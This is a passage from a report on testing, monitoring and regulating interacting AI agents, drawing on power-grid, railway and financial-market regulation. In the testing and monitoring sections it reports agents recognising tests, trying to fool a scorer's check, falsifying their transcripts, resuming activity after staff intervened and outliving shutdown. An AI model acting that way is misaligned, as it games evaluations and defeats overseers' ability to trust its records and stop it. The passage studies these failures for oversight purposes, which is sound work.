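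Faults that look like normal data are especially useful in tests. *AgentCheck* (2026) altered the responses that five agent configurations received from their tools. The agents passed about 92% of trials in which a tool failed to run properly, but only about 48% of trials in which a tool returned bad data. A test that only switches tools off will therefore overstate how robust a deployment is.

Tools for injecting faults are still incomplete. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can disturb messages between agents, model calls and tool calls, but its developers are still adding memory and coordination faults. A memory fault kept the AI Village agents searching for a mailing list that never existed.

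### What 300 clean runs are worth

Suppose the retailer runs the assembled system 300 times and nothing goes wrong. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the retailer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n clean runs, a good approximation is:

95% upper bound = 3 ÷ n

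To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the retailer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. If each run represents a week's trade in one product and the retailer sells 300 products, a failure rate of 1% means three failures a week, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 means one about every 33 weeks.

Test runs are rarely independent, because testers tend to reuse the same starting scenarios. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different groups and 1 if they are identical. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains the usual correction, which comes from survey statistics. With m runs in each group:

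effective number of runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the retailer ran ten scenarios 30 times each and ρ is 0.2, its 300 runs are equivalent to 300 ÷ 6.8, or about 44, independent runs. The upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 7%. Running the same ten scenarios more times would hardly help, because the effective number of runs can never exceed 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50. Running 300 different scenarios once each would be much better. An auditor who sees a report of 300 clean runs should ask how many different scenarios they started from.

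A correlation of 0.2 is not unusually high. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. It measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, so the 2,400 answers provided only as much information as 407 independent ones.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions that using an effective sample size in this kind of calculation gives only a rough approximation. The retailer also can't estimate ρ from 300 clean runs, because they contain no failures to compare. It could estimate ρ from a measure that varies between runs, such as the highest stock level in each, but failures may cluster differently.

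Even 30,000 clean runs provide little evidence about conditions that the tests left out. For rare failures, *Risk Analysis Techniques* recommends adversarial tests and injected faults over repeated tests under normal conditions. These methods are better at finding failures but do not show how common those failures will be, since the tester usually doesn't know how often the fault will occur in use.

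### After a change to a model or prompt

A test result applies to the agents tested. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques*, someone who rewords a prompt or adds a tool is "effectively testing a different agent", because group behaviour can be highly sensitive to small changes. At the invented rates used earlier, one of the five agents changes about every two days, and the retailer could not repeat 30,000 runs that often.

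The retailer could test several wordings of each prompt before deployment. If excess orders shrink under ten versions of the purchasing agent's prompt, there is less reason to worry about an eleventh. After each edit, the retailer could rerun a few revealing tests, such as the 100-unit disturbance, and save the full set for when it adopts a new model. It could also rely more on limits enforced by separate software, such as a weekly spending cap, because these hold whatever the prompt says.

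### When the other agent belongs to someone else

The retailer cannot put the supplier's sales agent in its own sandbox, and the supplier has the same problem with the retailer's purchasing agent. Reid and colleagues call this a "joint evaluation gap". As a fallback, they suggest testing against a range of plausible simulated counterparties.

This could work well for the ordering loop. Suppose the trading agreement requires the sales agent's response to stay within 10% of the ideal. The retailer tests its purchasing agent, which overreacts by 10%, against simulated sales agents across that range. Orders grow in nearly every case, because the gain is below 1 only if the sales agent underreacts by more than about 9%. If the retailer adjusts its agent to underreact by 10%, the gain is at most 0.90 × 1.10 = 0.99. Excess orders then shrink with any sales agent in the range, although slowly in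 the worst case. The retailer doesn't need to know how strongly the supplier's agent actually responds.

Testing against simulated suppliers works only if the retailer knows what to vary. If the simulated suppliers differ only in how strongly they respond, none of them will bluff about scarce stock or misread a deadline. Joint testing, in which several organisations test their agents together in one environment, replaces the simulated suppliers with the real supplier's agent. Reid and colleagues propose that shared agreements require joint tests and provide an environment whose results all participants can see. The methods are still under development, and Reid and colleagues cite Scaling Trust, a programme of the British research funder ARIA, as one effort under way.

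Joint testing can't cover a counterparty that the retailer has not met yet. It is also weak against a counterparty with something to hide. One false claim about stock is enough to prove that an agent can bluff, but an agent that negotiates honestly in every test may still be able to do so.

### Tests that mislead

Simulated counterparties tend to be too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in a customer-service benchmark and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and rarely objected to the agent's mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people.

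A fixed correction would not solve this. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers overstated an agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. The agent's success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A supplier's agent might be easier to imitate than the people simulated in both studies if the retailer knows which model it runs on, but the supplier probably keeps its instructions secret.

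The test environment can itself contain errors. In the pilot for *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), the sandbox ignored misspelled field names, so an agent that misspelled a field in a database filter received the whole database. The researchers threw out 51 pilot runs because of this and similar faults. They found the most serious fault by checking whether the sandbox was protecting the agent from its own mistakes; no failing test had revealed it.

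Agents may also recognise that they are being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, when asked to sort transcripts into tests and real use, labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Recognising a test need not change an agent's behaviour, but OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The agents in ExploitGym, for instance, spent days trying to fool a check they expected the scorer to make.

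Williams and colleagues got much closer to real conditions by taking real conversations and having the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled these transcripts as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real conversations. The retailer could similarly start its tests from past orders and messages.

Testers often use a language model as a judge because there are too many long transcripts for people to read. If the judge notices only half of the failures, 300 clean verdicts support an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate instead of 1%. Asking the same judge again adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, in one set of tests, ten ratings by the same model carried as much information as about 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones.

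A judge that runs on the same model as the agents may share their errors. *Memphis* (2026) is a simulated task based on an agent's real attempt to organise human workers. In it, one model simulated the world, graded the trials and served as the main agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques* recommends checking a judge against human verdicts, and rechecking it whenever the judge or the system changes meaningfully.

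Some failures appear only with more agents or more time than a test provides. Hundreds of OpenAI agents had been exchanging messages for days before they attacked Hugging Face, so a trial of five agents over an afternoon would almost certainly have missed the problem. Testers can add agents gradually and look for a tipping point, but the cost rises with each step. The agents' environment also changes after the test. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a booking agent passes a test against a handful of rivals, but six months later it is competing with dozens for the same slots.

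### Has anyone compared tests with deployment?

Researchers have done this for single agents and chatbots. Williams and colleagues estimated the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three OpenAI models and compared them with the rates in real use. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, although two of the three comparisons were retrospective. For the third model, GPT-5.4, using the previous model's rates as the estimate worked about as well overall.

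One prediction was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web. Most of the largest errors seemed to come from differences between the test environment and the real one.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of a customer-service agent at Nubank, a Brazilian bank. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.74. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but reversed the middle two. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because with only four versions, unrelated scores would correlate at least this strongly, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The simulation also replaced the bank's internal systems with invented responses, so it did not test delays or side effects in those systems,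 through which several agents might affect one another.

There seems to be no comparable published measurement for agents that interact with other agents. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) notes that researchers who simulate groups of agents rarely have real-world records to compare with their results. *Memphis* acknowledges that it has no evidence that its scores predict how an agent would do with real workers.

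*Risk Analysis Techniques* suggests allowing for this uncertainty by multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor. After 300 clean runs, the observed rate is zero, so multiplying it has no effect. The retailer should instead multiply the upper bound, so that a factor of five raises 1% to 5%. Nobody has the data to set the factor for interacting agents, and OpenAI's 21-fold error suggests that five could be too small.

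A better approach would be to run some of the same scenarios in both the simulation and the pilot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a method from robotics that combines many simulated trials with a few matched real ones. When the simulated results correlated poorly with the real ones, adding more simulated trials did not improve precision.

### Monitoring agents in use

Many companies already rely more on monitoring than on formal tests. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of the case studies used no benchmark set and relied on live comparisons, users' feedback and monitoring. Monitoring covers the real counterparties, the current prompts and the full number of agents. It also gathers evidence quickly. A retailer that orders 300 products every night observes 30,000 orders in 100 nights, but those orders are far from independent, and any failures have real consequences.

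Monitoring can prevent harm only if a person or software can detect the hazard and act before the harm becomes irreversible. The times below are rough judgements.

| Hazard | Warning sign | Time available | Can monitoring stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering loop | Orders rise while sales do not | Several nights | Yes, if someone acts on the alert |
| Price cut combined with a refund | Net payment falls below cost | Seconds | Only if software checks before paying |
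| Confidential data sent to the supplier | Restricted data in an outgoing message | None after sending | Only if software blocks the message |
| Pricing agents that keep prices high | Prices stay up although costs fall | Weeks | Perhaps, but the retailer profits and may not look |
| Shopping agents that all switch sellers at once | Demand jumps at one seller and collapses at others | Seconds to minutes | Only with an automatic halt across the market |

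If the retailer set an alert for excess orders above 150 units, the ordering loop would trigger it in the third round.

An alert is not enough if people misunderstand it. OpenAI's staff investigated an outage that the company's agents had caused, but the agents were soon exchanging messages again. Reviewers can also become overloaded and start approving everything. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into the review queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Monitoring should use records that the agents cannot edit, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts.

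The retailer must also be able to stop the problems it finds. If one agent has started others, they may keep running after it is shut down unless the shutdown signal reaches them too. For dealings with the supplier, Reid and colleagues recommend a waiting period before a transaction becomes final, so that people can cancel it. That would help with an inflated order, but it would also slow deliveries.

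Some hazards are invisible to any one company. The retailer can see its own orders but not that the supplier's other customers are all ordering more at the same time. Companies that share an agreement could pool their incident reports and other data to look for such patterns. In an open environment, no operator can see all the agents or halt them alone. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading, but Reid and colleagues find no equivalent that works across agent platforms. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everyone's agents.

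## How do regulators of power grids, railways and markets deal with approved parts that fail together?

Regulators of power grids, railways and financial markets mostly approve equipment or firms one at a time, but the approved parts then interact. Some have failed together, and regulators have had years to respond. In each sector, someone now has the job of studying the connected system, collecting data from its participants or stopping it when it goes wrong. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't assign any of these jobs for agents that belong to different companies.

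### Solar plants that switched off together

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in Southern California caused 15 short circuits on high-voltage power lines. Protective equipment cleared each one normally, in less than a tenth of a second. But after the one at 11:45 a.m., solar plants across a wide area cut their output by 1,178 megawatts, roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces. The cause was how the plants' inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into alternating current, responded to the disturbance while still connected to the grid.

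The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid, investigated the loss. Its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 megawatts of it to a false frequency reading. The grid runs at 60 hertz, and these inverters switched off within 10 milliseconds if they measured a drop to 57. The true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz, but the short circuit distorted the voltage wave, and inverters that calculated the frequency from a very short section of the wave got a number far too low.

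Inverters that paused because the voltage had dropped more than 10% below normal cut output by about another 450 megawatts. They took about two minutes to return to full output. A further 100 megawatts tripped for reasons the manufacturers were still investigating.

Most of the inverters worked as they were set to, and the settings came partly from the rules. A table in NERC's standard PRC-024-2 listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 hertz or less. Manufacturers read this as requiring inverters to switch off, although NERC's investigators thought the standard should only allow it. The standard also defined a voltage range in which plants must not trip, and some manufacturers and plant owners believed that pausing did not count as tripping.

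Product certification made the problem worse. The US electrical code required solar developers to install inverters certified under UL 1741, whose tests drew on a standard for small generators on local lines. Engineers had worried that such a generator might keep a disconnected stretch of line live, so it should disconnect quickly when something looks wrong, whereas a large plant on the main grid should stay connected. NERC concluded that developers were installing inverters that conflicted with its reliability standard "because they have to be UL 1741 certified".

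So the certificate missed the hazard and also helped to cause it. A similar rule for AI agents could do the same. Stopping whenever a message looks suspicious is sensible for one agent, so a test of that agent would reward it. But if thousands of agents receive the same odd message, they might all stop at once.

Testing single inverters revealed part of the problem. After the event, manufacturers played recordings of the distorted wave into their inverters, and one inverter model calculated a frequency very close to the 57-hertz limit. A laboratory could have found this earlier if somebody had known which input to try. But no test of one inverter could have shown how much power the grid might lose at once. NERC's task force simulated the western grid to estimate this, and found that one short circuit could push the voltage below the pausing threshold at inverters totaling about 7,200 megawatts.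 Grid operators keep enough reserve to replace their largest expected single loss, and losing 7,200 megawatts could far exceed that reserve.

### From the fire to the rule

NERC at first relied mainly on alerts and recommendations. The manufacturer whose inverters had misread the frequency agreed to add a five-second delay before they switched off. Once the grid operators knew what to look for, they found 11 such events between August 2016 and May 2017, including four on the day of the fire.

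The events continued. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) covers another wildfire in October 2017, and its *April and May 2018 Fault-Induced Solar PV Resource Disturbances Report* (2019) covers two more disturbances. In a later event near San Fernando, workers energised a line that was still short-circuited, and the grid lost about 1,000 megawatts of solar power. Western Power Pool's *Power Insights Podcast Episode 2* counts it as the fifth in the series. The repeated events suggest that advice was not enough, although California was also building solar plants quickly, so more solar capacity was exposed to each fault.

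In October 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, ordered it to write binding rules. The order, FERC's *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (2023), is usually called Order 901. It cited "at least 12 documented events", according to Perkins Coie's *FERC Directs NERC to Update Reliability Standards to Address Reliability Gaps*, and covered four areas:

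- data sharing between plant owners and the organisations that plan and run the grid
- validation of the models that represent each plant
- planning and operational studies of the grid
- performance, including the ability to stay connected during a disturbance, called ride-through

Only the last of these is mainly about the individual plant. The other three give planners the information they need to predict how plants will behave together, and require them to use it. The modelling rules also cover small generators in aggregate, because planners cannot model each rooftop installation separately. Akin Gump's *FERC Requires Enhanced NERC Reliability Standards to Support Clean Energy Transition* explains that FERC let NERC propose a different approach if NERC showed it was equally effective. A regulator can evidently require a study of the whole system without settling every detail of how to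 do it.

Henry's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* reports that three standards on performance and on recording disturbances had been approved by July 2025. FERC approved five more, on data sharing and model validation, in February 2026 (RTO Insider, *FERC Approves Latest IBR Standards*, 2026). NERC expected to file the last group by 4 November 2026. NERC's *Consideration of Directives from FERC Order 901* (2024), a document from the drafting stage, gave existing plants until January 2030, more than 13 years after the fire, to comply fully with the standard on recording disturbances.

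It is too early to say whether the binding rules work, and part of the problem may be permanent. One manufacturer told NERC that about 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to stop pausing at low voltage, and some manufacturers had gone out of business.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power in about 90 seconds. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators attributed the blackout to many interacting causes in its 472-page final report, published in March 2026. *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's account of the report, says that none of these causes alone would have brought the system down.

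The blackout was a feedback loop in voltage. Generators and other equipment can lower the voltage around them by absorbing what engineers call reactive power. When the voltage rose too high, some generators disconnected to avoid damage. They then stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. A transformer near Granada tripped first, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and 928 megawatts more within another two seconds. The retailer's ordering loop has the same structure, but each cycle takes a night.

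Some participants had broken their rules, and others had followed rules that turned out to be inadequate.

| Participant | Rule or design | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar plants | Absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to output | As output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose |
| Large conventional plants | Match a required level of reactive power at least 75% of the time | Several fell short, and Spanish rules imposed no financial penalty |
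| Plants' protective equipment | Stay connected up to a set voltage | Some disconnected below that voltage, and some without any time delay |
| Grid operator | Keep the main network below 435 kilovolts | Little or no margin remained before plants could disconnect |
| Automatic defence plans | Cut off customers when frequency falls | They worked as designed and could not stop the collapse |

The grid operator's limit shows how two acceptable rules can fail together. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. That left a margin of zero to five kilovolts, compared with 15 to 20 under the 420-kilovolt limit used elsewhere in Europe. Anyone who compared the two rules could have seen how small the margin was, just as the retailer could have checked its forecasting agent's assumption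 about prices against what its pricing agent was allowed to do.

The operator had also relied on an assumption that did not hold. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish grid, explained that its daily calculations always assumed that generators met their legal obligations. It had an interest in blaming the generators, and PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* notes that it denied any wrongdoing after the panel reported. But the panel's slides, in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), confirm that some generators diverged from the 75% requirement, while allowing that some may have had exemptions, and that many protection settings diverged from the rules or did not suit the system. (ENTSO-E is the association of European grid operators.)

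Renewable energy trade associations, which had their own interest, said in a statement published by Strategic Energy that renewable plants had not been legally allowed to help control voltage. Spain changed that rule on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout.

Inspecting each plant separately could have revealed the wrong protection settings and the missing reactive power. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and full compliance would have provided some of that reserve. But the wind and solar plants that kept reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, the 435-kilovolt limit and the defence plans would all have passed a compliance check, so the system also needed checks that went beyond compliance.

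Modelling the whole system also helped to rule out a lack of inertia, which some commentators had blamed for the blackout. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's simulations, in which Spain still lost synchronism with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia.

### Warnings that did not count as incidents

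In the half hour before the blackout, power on the grid swung back and forth in two episodes of several minutes each. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure and damped the swings, partly by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. These steps also raised the voltage. When the voltage was low during the swings, operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower the voltage. They had to reconnect them by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use and the rest could not be connected in time.

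None of the swings met the official criteria for an incident. According to the panel's chapter on those criteria, reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10% too high for only 16 seconds before it collapsed. A voltage violation had to last more than 30 seconds to count. A company that monitors agents could make the same mistake by setting an alert to fire only after an hour of unusual trading, when a failure could be over sooner.

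European law requires an expert panel to investigate incidents this serious, and operators unaffected by the blackout led this one. This is much stronger than asking the companies involved to investigate themselves, but Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies. The panel has since recommended a permanent framework for sharing data, joint drills, and a check after every unexpected disconnection, even on ordinary days.

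Those recommendations are voluntary. The panel also noted that the causes resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe, and it amended two recommendations from that investigation to address fast voltage rises. A good investigation of the first failure therefore did not prevent the second, which came less than a year later. The panel told national regulators that besides writing rules, they must monitor whether the rules work and use incentives and penalties to make participants comply.

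### Railways separate the part from its integration

EU railway law requires separate evidence that a component is good, that a subsystem is good and that the combination is safe. Under the EU's railway interoperability directive, 2016/797, the smallest unit is an "interoperability constituent", such as a balise, a transponder between the rails that sends data to passing trains. The manufacturer needs a certificate for it, usually from an independent assessor. The next unit is a subsystem, such as all the train-control equipment on board a train. An independent assessor must verify the subsystem and its interfaces.

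Even then, the train cannot be put on the market until the applicant shows that its subsystems are technically compatible with one another and with the network, and that they have been integrated safely. Before using the train on a particular route, the railway company must also check that the train is compatible with that route. A certificate for a balise makes these checks easier but cannot replace them.

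Regulation 402/2013 sets out the method for showing safe integration, a "common safety method" for assessing risk. It applies when a railway makes a significant change. The organisation proposing the change describes the system, including its boundaries and the other systems it interacts with, then identifies the hazards. It can show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised codes of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one already known to be safe, or by estimating the risk directly. An independent body then checks whether the organisation applied the process properly and whether the results are suitable.

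The regulation requires the organisations on each side of every relevant interface to identify and manage their shared hazards together, and the one proposing the change must coordinate this. If an organisation needs a safety measure that only its neighbour can carry out, it can transfer responsibility for the hazard to that neighbour, but only if the neighbour agrees. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent rules. Under rules like these, the retailer could not have connected its purchasing agent to the supplier's sales agent after looking only at its own side.

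The regulation also lists criteria for deciding whether a change is significant. They include novelty, complexity, how easily the change can be monitored or reversed, and "additionality", which means considering the change together with recent ones that seemed too small to matter. Additionality would prevent the retailer from skipping assessment for all 104 of its yearly prompt edits merely because each was minor.

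### Why certified train-control equipment still needed joint checks

The European Train Control System (ETCS) sends each train its speed limit and how far it may go, and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds either limit. It was meant to let a train from one manufacturer run on track equipped by another. In principle, train and track equipment that met the common specifications would work together.

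In practice, certified equipment did not always work together. The specifications left some functions optional, allowed national networks to engineer their lines differently and changed from version to version. Manufacturers could also read the same passage differently. Two pieces of equipment could therefore each pass their own assessment and still interpret the same message differently, as two companies' agents might with a field called "deadline".

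In 2019 the EU added compatibility checks for the European Train Control System (ETCS) to its technical rules for train control. The company responsible for each network defines the checks used to show that a train's on-board equipment works with the trackside equipment. These can include laboratory tests and test runs on the line. Lines engineered in the same way can share a compatibility type, and a train that has passed the checks for that type need not repeat them on each line.

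This grouping reduces the number of checks, and so their cost. Suppose there are 20 kinds of train and 50 lines, making 1,000 combinations. If the lines fall into five types, 100 sets of checks are enough. Companies could group agents in a similar way, but only if agents in the same group behaved alike. The railway can fix how a type of line is engineered, while an agent's behaviour may change with its prompt.

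Compatibility checks also miss some hazards. On 20 October 2017, four trains on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, a pilot installation of the European signalling system, received no data about temporary speed limits. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h instead of 30. Nobody was hurt. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that a signalling computer had restarted the previous evening without loading the limits, but a screen wrongly showed them as loaded.

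The designer had intended signallers to catch such an error by looking at that screen. The check therefore depended on the system it was meant to check, and neither approval nor testing had exposed this weakness. Using an agent's own log to judge whether the agent behaved well is the same mistake.

It is hard to tell whether the EU's integration rules have prevented accidents, both for the statistical reasons that make it hard to measure the effect of refinery audits on explosions and because railways improved their equipment, track and training over the same period. The compatibility checks are better evidence for a narrower point, that the EU still found it needed to test pairs of components together after years of certifying components against a detailed common specification.

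### The Flash Crash

US share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010. Unlike inverters, the trading algorithms involved had no regulatory approval. Most of the firms were registered or subject to exchange rules, but their algorithms could all be legal and still behave badly together.

The official report, by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), focused on one trader's sale of 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The trader used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. According to the report, as quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), this sale took 20 minutes, whereas the same trader had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a large programme,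 using a method that also considered price and time.

High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first. They then resold them, often to one another, so volume rose even though few new buyers had appeared. The algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling more (CNNMoney, 2010).

Under the 9% rule, such a loop grows whenever each contract the algorithm sells leads to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute. Suppose, as a simplification, that each sale always leads to 12. The algorithm then sells 9% of 12, or 1.08 contracts, for every one it sold before. A seller that limits itself to 9% of volume looks cautious in a calm market, and it would probably have passed a test under those conditions.

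Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts worth $1.9 billion. By the end of that period, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning, according to the official report, as quoted in *The Flash Crash*. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. Buyers returned. Prices then rallied by more than 40 points, according to testimony by the CME Group, which owns the exchange.

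The official account is incomplete. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and manipulation of this kind. According to CME's testimony, more than 250 firms were trading at the time, and the market was largely orderly for most of the hour. The pause is still good evidence that interrupting a fast feedback loop can work, because prices began to recover as soon as trading resumed. But it covered only the E-mini market. Selling had already spread to individual shares, and some of them kept falling after E-minis began to recover.

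### Limits, pauses and tests

Since 2011, US brokers that give customers direct access to an exchange have had to run automatic checks before sending each order, including checks for credit limits and obviously mistaken prices or sizes. Regulators had proposed that rule before the crash. They later introduced price bands for individual shares, and trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of its band.

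Regulators also tightened the market-wide circuit breaker. In 2010 it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which the Flash Crash never reached. The new version first halts trading after a 7% fall in the S&P 500. Some share-index futures have matching limits of 7, 13 and 20%, according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020). CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes the exchange's current safeguard, which can pause a whole group of related futures and their options when one contract moves too fast. This addresses part of the problem of 2010, when a pause in one contract left linked markets running.

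These safeguards have had mixed results. The market-wide breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time, though nobody knows what would have happened without it. On 24 August 2015, however, price bands designed for individual shares contributed to a wider failure by causing more than 1,200 separate pauses in shares and exchange-traded funds. A fund's value depends on the shares it holds, so traders struggled to price funds while some of those shares were not trading.

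The EU also requires trading firms to test their algorithms. Two sets of technical rules took effect in 2018, RTS 6 for trading firms and RTS 7 for trading venues. Under RTS 6, a firm must test an algorithm before using it, in an environment separate from live trading. The tests must show, among other things, that the algorithm does not contribute to disorderly markets and keeps working under stress. The firm must then release the algorithm cautiously, with limits on such things as order values and the number of venues. It also needs limits that apply before each trade and a way to cancel all its orders at once.

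RTS 7 requires trading venues to check that members' systems work with the venue's own, and to provide a place where members can test against disorderly conditions. Members must certify that they have tested their algorithms and explain how. This is much closer to a joint test than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. But neither set of rules requires rival firms to run their algorithms together. A firm can show that its selling algorithm copes with a simulated crash without learning how its rivals would respond to the selling.

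### Asking fifty firms what they would do

In June 2023, the Bank of England began its system-wide exploratory scenario with about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms. It gave them all the same hypothetical shock, a sudden geopolitical crisis lasting ten business days, and asked how it would affect them and what they would do. The Bank then combined their answers and went back to the firms over several rounds to explore how one firm's reaction changed conditions for the others (Bank of England, 2024).

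The Bank tested how the firms would act collectively, without passing or failing any of them, and found that their actions made the original shock worse. Many firms expected to raise cash in the repo market, where they would borrow against government bonds. The banks could have lent more but generally did not intend to at the start of the shock. In the corporate bond market, firms tried to sell much faster than buyers were willing to buy.

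The mismatch over lending arises because pension funds assume they can borrow from banks that have not guaranteed to lend. A pension fund's plan to borrow and a bank's plan to lend less in a crisis may each look sound to the firm's own supervisor. The exercise found the conflict by putting the plans together. The Bank concluded that analysing one sector at a time would not have revealed what it learned from interactions across the system. Lee Foulger, who presented the findings for the Bank, made the same point about behaviour that is rational for each firm (Foulger, 2024, *The SWES*).

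Firms in the exercise described what they would do in an imaginary crisis, but frightened traders may act differently in a real one. The Bank itself says that a different shock or different starting positions would have changed the results. The exercise also took 17 months from launch to final report. That may be acceptable for pension funds, but AI agents that change every few days would have changed many times before the report appeared.

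The Bank of England launched a second exercise in December 2025, on private markets, with two rounds so that it could again take account of interactions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches system-wide exploratory scenario exercise focussing on private markets* (2025).

### What financial authorities say about AI agents

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee named greater use of AI in financial markets as one of four areas to watch. Members of Parliament later accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened and urged it to run AI-specific stress tests. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation on 1 April 2026. She wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the system, but that the risk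 could grow rapidly. The Bank was working with foreign counterparts on simulations of when AI trading agents might herd, meaning all buy or sell together.

Breeden's tone had changed somewhat three months later, in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to central bankers. She said authorities now had to ask whether the system could observe and contain the models' combined behaviour, as well as whether firms could use models well. She raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches for faulty AI models, and of giving agents objectives that take public policy into account. She said existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that human approval of every action was unlikely to be realistic.

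Reuters read the speech as a possible shift towards AI-specific rules (Seers, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*). That seems fair, though the speech contained questions and experiments rather than rules. It matters mainly because Breeden is the Bank's deputy governor. The Bank already has registered firms, trading data, circuit breakers and experience of a system-wide exercise, and she still doubted that these would be enough for agents.

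### Who does what

The table compares the arrangements in the three sectors with those for the retailer and its supplier. It simplifies, because rules differ between countries.

| | Power grids | EU railways | Financial markets | Retailer and supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gets approved or tested separately | Inverters and power plants | Components, subsystems and vehicles | Firms, and in the EU their algorithms | Each agent; the retailer's management system |
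| Who models the whole | Grid operators and planners | Whoever proposes a significant change, for the system it affects | Authorities, occasionally, as in the Bank of England's exercise | Nobody has to |
| Who must share data | Plant owners and grid operators | Organisations on both sides of an interface | Firms, with venues and regulators | Each company, only as the trading agreement requires |
| Who can stop the system | Grid operators and automatic protection | Signallers and automatic train control | Exchanges and regulators | Each company, for its own agents only |
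| Who investigates | NERC in North America; an expert panel in Europe | An independent national body | Regulators | Each company for itself |

A regulator could fill some of the gaps in the last column by assigning the missing jobs, but some of the arrangements in the other columns depend on conditions that agents may not meet. The gaps don't mean that agents are harmless or that nobody has thought about them.

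### Where the comparison fails

Engineers can describe a power grid with equations. The Iberian panel concluded that "The Power System is governed by Physics", and its members could simulate what would have happened with more inertia or more reactive power. No comparable equations predict how two language models will negotiate. Manufacturers could reproduce the fault by replaying a recorded wave into an inverter, whereas a company that replays the same messages to an agent may get a different answer each time. Grid engineers' advantage is only a matter of degree, since known physics did not prevent the first blackout of its kind in Europe, and financial regulators manage without such equations.

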